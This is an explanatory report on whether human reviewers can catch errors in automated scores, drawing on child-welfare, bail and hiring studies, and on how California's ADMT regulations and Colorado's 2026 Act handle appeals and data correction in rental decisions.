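Some of the best evidence that people can resist a wrong score comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers on the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from public records. The software looked up some inputs incorrectly, often returning zero instead of the actual figure, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

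In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same.

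The families' later treatment suggests the workers were detecting real risk. If a report was investigated, a social worker visited the family and decided whether to open a case. Among the investigated reports in that range of displayed scores, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The county flagged the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker who wanted to skip one needed a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of all the flagged reports they saw and 57% of those flagged by mistake, although some of the families flagged by mistake may have needed an investigation anyway.

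The workers may not have realised that the software was faulty, but they heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to do the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, but could not test them separately, and they ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Most of the errors were small, so the study provides little evidence about how people cope with a score that is badly wrong all the time.

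### Judges who overrule the prediction

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges, reached a less encouraging result. It examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judge could overrule it for any reason. Judges did so in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which the algorithm recommended detention.

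A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if she chooses well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those people were in jail, so nobody could see how they would have behaved if released. The court's rota assigned judges to similar defendants more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate how the whole group would have behaved.

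The judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the average rate. Ten per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm, but the rest did worse, and nearly 70% of all the judges overrode it no more accurately than chance. Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025, with the same main results.

The better judges seem to have gained their advantage from facts that the algorithm lacked. They had no more experience than their colleagues and used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of somebody else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that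 arrest gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

To let only the good 10% hear appeals, an organisation would need to know who they are. Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, the estimates were too imprecise to show this reliably. A landlord with forty appeals a year has far too few cases to find out this way.

The two American studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Allegheny's workers were resisting scores based on wrong inputs, and they had the right information in front of them. The judges were mostly trying to improve on scores based on correct inputs. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and in which they seldom asked questions. So people may be fairly good at spotting that a score does not fit the facts but poor at making a better prediction from the same facts.

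Neither study covered appeals. People often appeal because they know something about their own case, and they can bring evidence. This should make a reviewer's overrides better than a judge's unprompted ones, though we can only guess by how much. Bail decisions also have an unusually narrow aim. A reviewer who reverses a loan refusal because the rule is unfair is not trying to predict anything, so counting missed payments would not show whether the reversal was right.

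### Recruiters, bankers and a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

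Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some saw advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and some saw advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the professionals followed the two models equally often. Even when a model rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The models still changed the results. Without a model, they slightly favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men.

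The overseers therefore let much of the model's bias through, even though they were sceptical of it and overrode it constantly. Their overrides partly reflected their own preferences, such as favouring applicants from their own country. A reviewer can override a system often without correcting what is wrong with it, so a high override rate is poor evidence that review works.

Most participants would have earned more by following either model every time. That comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people whom the professionals later judged. The professionals also never met the applicants or heard an appeal. In follow-up interviews with thirteen of the professionals, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the models. A reviewer who works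 for the landlord may well do the same when deciding an appeal.

### Scores, recommendations and written reasons

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. A reviewer makes an error of omission if she never opens an applicant's file because the score looks normal. She makes an error of commission if she reads a letter that clears the applicant but still upholds a deduction because the computer made it.

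Anchoring is a related effect, in which a number that people have already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Suppose the reviewer would give the applicant 62 points if she had never seen the system's score. She sees 40 first and moves just a tenth of the way towards it:

(0.9 × 62) + (0.1 × 40) = 59.8

The applicant now falls short of 60. It can be sensible for a reviewer to move their judgement towards the score if the score is good evidence. But the score of 40 is based partly on the stranger's violation, so the reviewer should see only the score from the re-run.

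How an organisation presents a prediction can matter as much as the prediction. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research by the economist Alex Albright on Kentucky's courts, where judges changed their bail decisions when they began to see recommendations, although the underlying risk predictions had not changed. Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it.

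A reviewer in a letting agency has much the same incentive. Everyone in the office will know she made the decision if she accepts an applicant who then stops paying. But if she wrongly upholds a refusal, the applicant rents somewhere else and nobody at the agency learns that the applicant would have been a good tenant.

Outside pressure does not reliably improve reviewers' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The extra scrutiny seems to have made them more cautious about their reputations without making them better at predicting misconduct.

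Adding a second reviewer can make matters worse. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised US officers on whether to detain immigrants. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though it now made many more of them, and supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers who did. A tenancy appeal that passes from a clerk to a manager offers little protection if both assume that the computer's answer is the normal one.

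Newer systems often produce a paragraph of reasons with a score or instead of one. A language model might write that the applicant "has a pattern of tenancy violations and limited means". This gives a reviewer more to check, because she can compare each claim with the file. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece from ChatGPT's early days, points out that millions of users had easily spotted the chatbot's factual errors. But those users were often asking about things they knew or could look up. A reviewer doesn't have that knowledge of a stranger's tenancy, and an invented detail may look just like a real one.

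Fluent reasons may also persuade people who would have questioned a number alone. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. In one, the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Those experiments mostly used older kinds of model, but the danger seems at least as great with a language model, which can write plausible reasons for accepting or refusing the applicant with equal ease. A reviewer should therefore treat the model's explanation as claims to check, not as a record of how it reached its answer.

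### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. These policies all assume that people can oversee algorithms reliably, and Green argues that nearly all the evidence is against this. Police officers in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

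An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, so it is odd that the agency then asks the same staff to pick out the algorithm's bad predictions. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, the risk assessment in Glenn Rodríguez's case, when sentencing offenders. The court doubted COMPAS's accuracy but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that may never change a sentence has no purpose, and that if the court did not trust the score, it should have kept it out of sentencing.

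Oversight can also shift blame onto the people overseeing a system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make mistakes, but they had not chosen to use such a system.

Most of this criticism is convincing, and it applies to appeals as well as to checks before a decision. Green notes that a right to human intervention afterwards puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom will not know how to use that right. A landlord could likewise defend a useless score by pointing out that anyone can appeal, even though the score would still harm applicants who never do.

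The argument is weaker when the reviewer hears new evidence. Green says that if an algorithm ignores something essential, the agency should change the algorithm or stop using it. That is right for common facts. If investigations later cleared many applicants of their recorded violations, the landlord should add an input for the result. But nobody can add an input for every rare fact that could decide a case, and a landlord who used no automated system would still need a way to hear about such facts. Many of the studies Green cites also gave people no decisive facts that the algorithm lacked. They show that people second-guess predictions badly, but provide less evidence about whether people can assess new evidence such as a bank statement.

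Green does not want to abandon human judgement either, but proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval before they start. An appeal procedure could meet that demand for evidence more easily than a general promise of staff oversight. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails.

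A landlord could run such a test by slipping 100 invented appeals into the queue, 20 of them with a planted error. Suppose reviewers find 15 of the 20 errors but also report errors in 24 of the 80 files that have none. They have caught three-quarters of the mistakes, but 24 of their 39 corrections are wrong. The landlord would learn this only by including files without errors. The test works for factual errors because the landlord knows the right answer. To check judgement, the landlord can at least give the same file to several reviewers and see whether they agree, though they may all agree on a bad answer.

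Results from real cases are harder to use. The landlord can see whether tenants accepted on appeal pay their rent, but not whether applicants refused again would have paid. If every tenant accepted on appeal pays on time, the reviewers may be excellent judges, or they may be so cautious that they refuse many others who would also have paid.

### Judging before seeing the score

One way to reduce anchoring is to have the reviewer form a provisional view before she sees the system's answer. Green counts this among the more promising ideas and cites experiments in which it improved joint decisions. This takes longer because the reviewer has to read the file properly instead of just looking for reasons to agree.

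In an appeal, unlike in those experiments, the reviewer knows that the system refused the applicant, because otherwise there would be no appeal. The landlord can hide the score and the reasons, but can hide the refusal only by mixing in some files from accepted applicants. This would be worth doing occasionally as a check. If reviewers working blind would refuse a third of the people the system accepted, that suggests their disagreements with its refusals reflect more noise and less insight.

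The right order also depends on the task. A reviewer checking who committed a violation on file has to see the entry, and guessing first doesn't help. A reviewer looking for implausible inputs needs to see all the inputs but not the score. To account for a missing fact, a reviewer has to know what the formula already counts. If an applicant explains that she was short of money, and the system has already deducted 10 points for low income, a reviewer who lowers her score again counts the same fact twice.

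In a full reconsideration, it would be reasonable for the reviewer to read the applicant's evidence and the corrected file, then write down a provisional decision with reasons before looking at the new score and how the system calculated it. She can then change her mind, but has to write down why. If she sees from the calculation that she overlooked the applicant's income, she should change her decision. If her only reason for changing it is that the score is lower than she expected, she should look for the cause first.

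The landlord should require reviewers to give a short written answer to the applicant's main point, whether they uphold or override the automated decision. Many organisations make staff justify an override but let them agree with a click, so agreeing is less work. Requiring a written answer in both cases reduces that difference and gives the applicant something she can dispute.

### Whether AI should assist the review

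An appeal can involve hundreds of pages, and a reviewer with twenty minutes will miss things. A language model could search the file, translate a letter, list every entry whose name or address conflicts with another document, and link each one to its source. The reviewer can check these results quickly by opening the document. If a stranger's violation has been entered in someone's file, the model might find the mismatched date of birth before anyone complains.

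Asking the model whether the appeal should succeed, however, gives the reviewer a second recommendation when they are supposed to be setting aside the first, and the two may not be independent. If another system errs in 10% of cases, and its errors are independent of those made by the landlord's system, it would disagree with nine out of ten of that system's mistakes. A copy of the same model with new instructions might catch hardly any of them, and its agreement would look like confirmation to the reviewer.

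Even a summary can influence the result by leaving something out. If the model condenses the applicant's letter to "disputes violation; cites personal circumstances", it omits the hospital stay, and the reviewer has no reason to look for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Allegheny's tool. Showing workers the inputs behind each score might have revealed the fault, but it might also have discouraged them from opening the original records, which had the correct figures.

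AI could sensibly find and organise the evidence, while the reviewer reads the applicant's statement in full and makes her provisional decision without a recommendation from the AI. The landlord could then use a model to check her draft for factual errors or points in the letter she has not answered. Planted errors would show whether reviewers using the model catch more than reviewers without it. Both groups should have the same amount of time, because an organisation that buys such a tool may plan to give each reviewer more appeals rather than more time for each one.

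## California: a human appeal in place of an opt-out

From 1 January 2027, a business in California that lets a computer decide who gets a flat or a loan must normally let people opt out of the automated decision. It can avoid this duty by letting them appeal to a human instead. Californians therefore have a right to appeal against an automated decision only if the business chooses this option.

The rules are part of the *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations*, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote under the state's privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The agency's board adopted the latest version in July 2025, another state office approved it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses got an extra year to comply with the part on automated decisions. The CCPA covers for-profit businesses that have large revenues or deal heavily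 in personal data, so it does not apply to public agencies or to most landlords with only a few flats.

### When a decision counts as automated

In California, automated decision-making technology (ADMT) means technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making, or to "substantially replace" it. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must do or have all of the following:

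- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A leasing agent who sees "no" on a screen and sends the refusal letter fails this test. An agent passes if they know what goes into the score, read the whole file, and are free to accept somebody who scores 55. The landlord is then not using ADMT, so the rules on automated decisions give the applicant no right to a notice, an explanation, an opt-out or an appeal, even if the agent agreed with the score.

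Oddly, this means an applicant refused by software alone may be able to send evidence to a reviewer, who must consider it, while one refused by an agent who studied the score has no such right, even if the agent never heard her side. People who review scores often let errors through or add their own, so an agent's involvement before the decision is a poor substitute for an appeal.

How much this matters depends on how strictly the CPPA applies the test. Some businesses wanted it to require only that staff be equipped to analyse outputs, not that they review each result. The CPPA rejected this change in *FSOR Appendix B*, which answers comments on the revised rules, but added that a reviewer need not examine "all" the information. The test therefore seems to apply to each decision, so a landlord whose agent reads only the borderline files would still be using ADMT for the rest.

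The type of software does not matter. The definition excludes calculators and spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making. The invented landlord's formula would fit in a spreadsheet, but it would still be ADMT if it refused applicants by itself. A language model that processed each application and output "accept" or "refuse" would also be ADMT.

The duties apply only to "significant decisions", meaning decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare. Advertising does not count, nor does turning someone away solely because no flat is vacant.

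The CCPA exempts personal information to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act governs its use, so an applicant whose landlord bought a tenant screening report may have to rely on the federal dispute process. The invented landlord below is large enough for the CCPA to apply and collects tenancy records directly from former landlords.

### The human appeal exception

Section 7221(b)(1) of the regulations sets out what a business must do if it wants to offer an appeal and not an opt-out.

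| What the business must do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| Let the consumer appeal to a human who can overturn the decision | Whether that person must be independent of whoever chose the system |
| Have the reviewer analyse the output and any other information relevant to changing the decision | How far the reviewer should defer to the output |
| Have the reviewer consider what the consumer submits | Whether the reviewer must answer it |
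| Choose a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output | Whether the reviewer must know how well the output predicts anything |
| Give the reviewer authority to change the decision based on their analysis | When the reviewer ought to change it |
| Explain clearly how to appeal, and make it easy and short | How long the consumer has to appeal |

California's rules do not limit the appeal to factual errors. The applicant can send a letter about her hospital stay as well as proof that a violation belongs to someone else, and the reviewer must consider both. A landlord who told reviewers to reverse decisions only when the data were wrong would probably lose the exception, because those reviewers could not use their own analysis to change a decision.

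But the exception does not amount to full reconsideration either, because it sets no standard of review. One reviewer could decide the case from scratch while another checked only whether a 15-point deduction was defensible. They might reach opposite results on the same file, and both would appear to comply.

A reviewer who finds a wrong input does not have to run the system again. They could decide, without calculating the new score, that the stranger's violation made no difference. The reviewer may also work for the manager who set the threshold.

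Some commenters worried that reviewers would lack time, and asked the CPPA to require "sufficient authority, resources, and time" for the humans whose involvement takes a decision outside the rules. The CPPA replied that the duty to analyse the output already includes spending the necessary time and resources on it. The appeal exception uses the same words, so the same reading should apply. That reading would help a regulator act against a business whose reviewers handled an appeal every thirty seconds, but it gives honest businesses little idea of how much time is enough.

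### Whether the business must give reasons

Businesses must give reasons in several related situations. If a business refuses to correct data or to give information about its ADMT, it must explain the basis for the refusal. It must also explain why if it rejects an opt-out request as fraudulent or takes longer than 45 days to respond to an appeal.

When the business decides the appeal, it only has to "respond". The sections on appeals, deadlines, notices and access do not require it to give reasons for the result or address the applicant's main point, so "We have reviewed your appeal and our decision is unchanged" might be enough. The applicant could then ask for information about the ADMT, but that request covers how the system worked and how the business used its output, and does not clearly cover why a reviewer agreed with that output.

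She could also complain to the agency, but she could not sue under the CCPA, which lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. If she makes a sworn complaint, the agency must tell her in writing what it has done or plans to do, and why. She may therefore learn why the agency did not investigate the landlord without learning from the landlord why she cannot have the flat.

### Why the appeal is only an exception

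The CCPA required the agency to write rules on access to ADMT and on opting out of it, but did not mention appeals. One commenter proposed replacing the opt-out with a right to appeal after an adverse decision, as in Colorado. The agency replied that it could not amend the CCPA.

This explains why the rules start from an opt-out. It is less convincing as a reason for having no general right to appeal, because the agency also says it can adopt further regulations that serve the CCPA's purposes, so it could have tried to require both. Another commenter asked the CPPA to keep the opt-out even where a business offers an appeal. The agency answered that the rules balance privacy with flexibility and that it would monitor the market.

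The agency's practical argument for letting an appeal replace the opt-out is that some businesses cannot involve a human when they make a decision but can do so afterwards. A lender that approves loans in seconds is a plausible example. But the exception also covers other businesses, so a landlord who could easily have an agent read every file may still offer only appeals.

Many businesses will probably offer an appeal instead of an opt-out, because only people who have been refused have much reason to appeal, and many of them will not bother. A business that offers an opt-out needs a second way of deciding cases for anybody who asks. One business commenter objected that the appeal was the same as a complete opt-out, but the two seem different for applicants too. Someone who opts out gets a decision made without the ADMT, whereas someone who appeals asks a reviewer to depart from an existing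 refusal.

### Notice, access and deadlines

A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision must give people a notice before or when it collects their information. Under section 7220, the notice must name the specific decision and describe the kinds of personal information that affect the output, the type of output, and how the business will use the output. If the business relies on the human appeal exception, the notice must also explain how to appeal.

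The applicant therefore learns about the appeal when she applies for the flat. She may receive similar notices from ten landlords, and by the time one refuses her, she may not remember which ones offered an appeal. The rules do not require the landlord to remind her in the refusal letter.

After the decision, she can use section 7222 to ask how the system was used in her case. The landlord must tell her what it used the system for, the outcome, and enough about the logic for her to understand how the system turned her information into an output. The answer "may include" the parameters and her own result. It is hard to see how anybody could explain the invented formula's logic without mentioning the 15-point deduction. A business using a complex model could try to satisfy the rule with a general account and no score.

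It can also leave out trade secrets and information that would help people commit fraud. Some businesses wanted to withhold all confidential business information, but the agency refused. Another commenter argued that listing the parameters of a system with trillions of variables would be impossible and would not help anyone. That is a fair objection to listing every parameter, but an applicant needs to know which facts about her mattered, and the rule lets the business tell her that in plain words.

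Section 7021 sets the same deadlines for appeals, access requests and corrections. The business must confirm receipt within 10 business days and respond within 45 calendar days. It can take another 45 days if it gives notice and explains why. An applicant who first asks for an explanation and then appeals could wait up to 180 days for the two answers, and the landlord does not have to keep the flat empty in the meantime.

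She must also prove who she is. A business can deny an appeal if it cannot verify her identity within the first 45 days, but it may not demand the same verification for an opt-out. Checking identity helps stop strangers from seeing or interfering with people's files. It may cause difficulty for somebody whose file already contains a stranger's details, as Rebecca Sheppard found when TransUnion doubted that her own letter had come from her.

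### Hiring, admission, work and pay

Some businesses may not have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal. The exception for hiring and admissions applies if a business uses ADMT solely to assess somebody's ability to do the job or complete the course. The exception for employees' work and pay applies if a business uses ADMT solely to assign work or set compensation. In both cases, the ADMT must work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate.

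An employer could therefore reject a job applicant by computer, without any human reading the application, and not have to offer an appeal. The applicant would get the notice and could ask how the system reached its answer. If the explanation showed that her file was missing a qualification, she could ask the employer to correct the file, but not to reconsider her application. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' survey valued both protections that this exception removes.

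The CPPA defends the hiring exception by arguing that an opt-out may not be feasible, for example when an employer is filling jobs for the same day. That is a good reason not to delay a hire, but it does not explain why an employer that takes three weeks to fill a post should have the same exception, or why a rejected applicant could not appeal afterwards and be considered for the next vacancy.

The exceptions do not cover promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal. When a business asked for an exception covering every employment decision, the agency answered that an employer is unlikely to dismiss so many people in a day that an opt-out becomes unworkable. An employer that dismisses someone by software alone must therefore offer either an opt-out or an appeal, but it may offer neither when the same software cuts someone's pay.

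The business is largely left to judge initially whether its system "works". A worker advocate feared that employers could just declare that their systems qualified. The agency replied that employers must actually comply. That is legally correct, but an individual worker would find it hard to show that a system does not work, because the evidence lies in its results for many people. Businesses also disliked the test and wanted to show only that they had taken reasonable steps to check whether their systems worked. That standard would have been easier to meet, but it would have required some checking.

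### The right to correct

The CCPA's right to correct is separate from the rules on automated decisions. It applies to inaccurate personal information that a business holds, whether a computer or a person uses it. An applicant therefore keeps this right even if an agent reviewed her score. Section 1798.106 of the Civil Code creates the right, and section 7023 of the regulations explains how businesses must apply it.

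The business must consider the "totality of the circumstances", including where the information came from, what documents support it, and whether it is objective or subjective. It may refuse to correct an entry only if it decides that the entry is more likely than not accurate, so the consumer should win if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of proof is therefore clearer than under federal credit law, although the business makes the first judgement on the evidence.

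If a business did not create the information and has no documents to support it, the consumer's word may be enough to have it corrected. If the business does have documents, it may ask the consumer for evidence to rebut them. It should consider how reliable its documents are, and may ask for less evidence when the information is harming the consumer. It must consider whatever the consumer sends, and if it refuses the correction, it must explain why.

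Robbin Ward, whose daughter rented a home in his name, might do better under these rules than he did in the Tenth Circuit, since a business would have to weigh his account even though no document could settle the dispute. But the business could still find the signed application more convincing than his denial.

California's rules also cover errors that reappear after being corrected. In one of the CPPA's examples, a business gets regular updates from a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. The business must ensure that the next update does not overwrite a correction. It must also pass the correction to its contractors, and must either tell the consumer where the wrong entry came from or tell the source to correct it.

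Unlike Colorado's right to correction, California's does not exclude opinions, predictions and scores outright. The CCPA counts some inferences as personal information, and when a business judges whether an entry is accurate, it must consider whether the entry is subjective. An applicant could therefore ask a landlord to correct an estimate of her income, but would find it much harder to challenge a forecast that she will miss a payment.

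The main weakness is that a business does not have to decide again after correcting the data. Section 7023 requires it to correct the data, keep them correct and confirm what it has done. Elsewhere in the regulations, the agency acknowledges that refusing a correction may lead to the "denial of services or opportunities", but the section provides no further step for a person who has already lost an opportunity by the time the data are corrected.

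The applicant can partly solve this by sending the same evidence with an appeal, if the landlord offers one. But the correction request and the appeal run separately, so the reviewer might decide the appeal before anyone has settled what the record should contain. The rules allow an organisation to check the disputed entry first and give the reviewer the corrected score, but don't require it to.

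### From the draft to the final rules

The agency narrowed the rules as it drafted them. Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* describes an early version that covered any system using computation to "facilitate human decisionmaking", even as one part of a process. The formal draft, the CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), was narrower, but still much broader than the final rules.

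| | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Also covers those whose output is a key factor in a human's decision | Covers only those used without human involvement |
| Decisions | Also includes insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Leaves these out |
| Appeal reviewer | Understands the decision and its consequences for the consumer | Can interpret the output, and analyses it with other relevant information |
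| Notice after a refusal | Required within 15 business days for housing, loans and some other decisions | Not required |
| Hiring and pay exceptions | Business must evaluate the system and adopt safeguards | System must work and not unlawfully discriminate |

The change to the definition of ADMT matters most. The draft gave the example of a person who uses a score as a primary factor in a significant decision. A landlord whose agent relied on the score in this way would have had to offer an opt-out or an appeal. Under the final rules, the landlord does not have to offer either if the agent meets the test for human involvement.

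The CPPA explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to focus on a higher-risk use of the technology, simplify compliance, and bring California closer to other jurisdictions. It estimates that 5,233 firms, or 10% of the businesses it counted, will have to follow the ADMT rules. It based this figure on its own knowledge of how businesses use ADMT, so the figure is best read as a rough guess. The number may also change, because the rules stop applying to a business that adds a qualified reviewer to each decision.

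Some businesses still thought the definition was too broad. They feared it would cover routine software that employers had used for decades, and one wanted it to apply only to fully automated systems. The agency replied that the CCPA is not limited to decisions made "solely" by machines.

Consumer and worker groups made the opposite complaint. Greenlining (2025), an advocacy group, wrote that the new language might show the agency "prioritizing industry motives over reasonable consumer protections". Other commenters compared the change with New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which they said companies had avoided by keeping a person nominally in charge. The CPPA answered that a business cannot escape the rules by certifying itself exempt, and that it would break the law if it used ADMT without complying.

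This reply covers businesses that pretend to have human involvement, but not those that really have it and whose staff nearly always follow the score. The critics were mostly worried about these businesses, and the final definition deliberately leaves them out.

The draft would have let a business appoint an appeal reviewer who understood housing decisions but not the scoring system. The final version requires the reviewer to understand and analyse the system's output, which should help them notice when the output does not fit the facts. But the reviewer no longer has to understand what a refusal means for the applicant, which seems useful to know when deciding how much risk to accept.

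Dropping the requirement to send a notice after a refusal is harder to defend. From that notice, the applicant would have learned that the landlord had used ADMT, that she could ask how it worked, and how to appeal and send documents. The agency removed it to reduce the number of notices, since people would already have received one before the decision. In a first-round letter published by the CPPA, a commenter had warned that consumers would tire of extra notices. That is a real problem, but a notice after a refusal goes only to people who have a reason to read it. If the agency had to choose between the two notices, the later one would probably have helped more people to appeal.

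The same commenter objected to the cost and cited the agency's forecast that the whole package would eliminate 98,000 jobs. The CPPA says that this was a first-year estimate and that it expected gains later. Totals for the whole package are a poor guide to appeals, because cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the revised package's cost. The agency estimates that the ADMT rules will cost about $448 million over ten years, or roughly $86,000 for each of the 5,233 firms. That estimate covers notices, opt-outs and access requests as well as appeals.

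### The three rental complaints in California

Suppose the landlord's system refuses the applicant without human involvement, and the landlord offers an appeal so as not to offer an opt-out.

She has two ways to dispute the violation that belongs to a stranger. She can ask for the information the landlord holds about her and then request a correction. If the former landlord supplied the entry and the new landlord has no document to support it, her statement that she never lived there may be enough to get it corrected. A correction would fix her file but leave the refusal in place. She can also raise the error in an appeal, where the reviewer has to consider it and can change the decision. Neither route guarantees that she will learn her new score is 55, though she could ask how the system reached the original 40.

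The record of the violation she was later cleared of is harder to correct, because the landlord could say that the field only records reports. Under the CCPA, businesses must consider the purpose for which they use information, so she could make an argument like the one that succeeded in *Deldits*. But a business could reasonably be unsure whether "inaccurate" covers this case.

On appeal, she does not need to prove that the entry is inaccurate. She can send the letter clearing her, and the reviewer must consider it even if it only makes an accurate entry less important. This makes the appeal much more useful to her than a right limited to correcting factual errors. But the reviewer can still give the letter no weight, and does not have to explain why.

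The right to correct does not help with her complaint that 15 points is too harsh, because the landlord recorded the violations and applied the deduction as it intended. The reviewer may consider that complaint on appeal. They must consider her evidence about the hospital stay, and they have the power to accept her despite the formula. But they can also decide that the formula is reasonable and leave the decision unchanged. Even if they agree that old violations should generally count for less, these provisions do not require them to tell anyone.

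If a leasing agent studies the score and the file before refusing her, the landlord owes her no appeal under these rules. She can still have the stranger's violation removed, and can ask the landlord to reconsider her application, but the landlord is free to say no.

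## Colorado: separate rights to correction and human review

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado landlord who refuses an applicant partly because of an automated score must, if asked, tell the applicant how to correct the data behind the decision and give them a chance to have a person review the decision. The right to human review applies after any refusal the law covers, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In California, offering a human appeal is optional, and a business that offers one does not have to offer an opt-out.

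Both rights come from Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The Act left much of the detail to the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who adopted rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that those rules were still not final in early December and that a court order was preventing Weiser from enforcing the Act.

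### What the Act replaced and whom it covers

The Act repealed a 2024 law that aimed to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main requirements legislators removed include a duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the state never implemented the older law.

Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, but the Act does not require a landlord to look for problems in a scoring system before using it, so more depends on people who complain.

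The Act covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A landlord whose leasing agent reads the whole file and makes up her own mind would fall outside California's rules, but Colorado's Act still covers the landlord if the score affected the agent's decision. The Act also extends to insurance and public benefits, and it counts employees and job applicants as consumers. Someone rejected for a job by a computer can therefore ask for a review, which they may not be able to do in California because of its hiring exception.

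Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with the Act, and most of it does not apply to healthcare organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they are hiring. The Act also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. It would cover the invented landlord's formula if the formula refused applicants by itself, but perhaps not if an agent worked through it in a spreadsheet.

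Within 30 days of a covered refusal, the landlord must describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and explain the applicant's rights. California's agency dropped a similar notice requirement from its rules.

### The two rights

The right to correction applies to personal data that is "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". A stranger's violation recorded against the applicant is plainly incorrect. "Materially inaccurate" might also cover the violation of which an investigation later cleared the applicant. The Act doesn't define either phrase, so a landlord could argue that they mean the same thing.

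Legislators excluded "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from correction. The applicant cannot demand that the landlord change her score from 40 to 60, but she can correct an input and ask for a new decision. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers an estimate of her income that the landlord has bought. Even if her payslips prove the estimate wrong, the landlord could call it a "prediction" and refuse to correct it.

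Human review does not depend on finding an error. Under the Act, the landlord chooses the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also:

- consider relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not "default to the system output"
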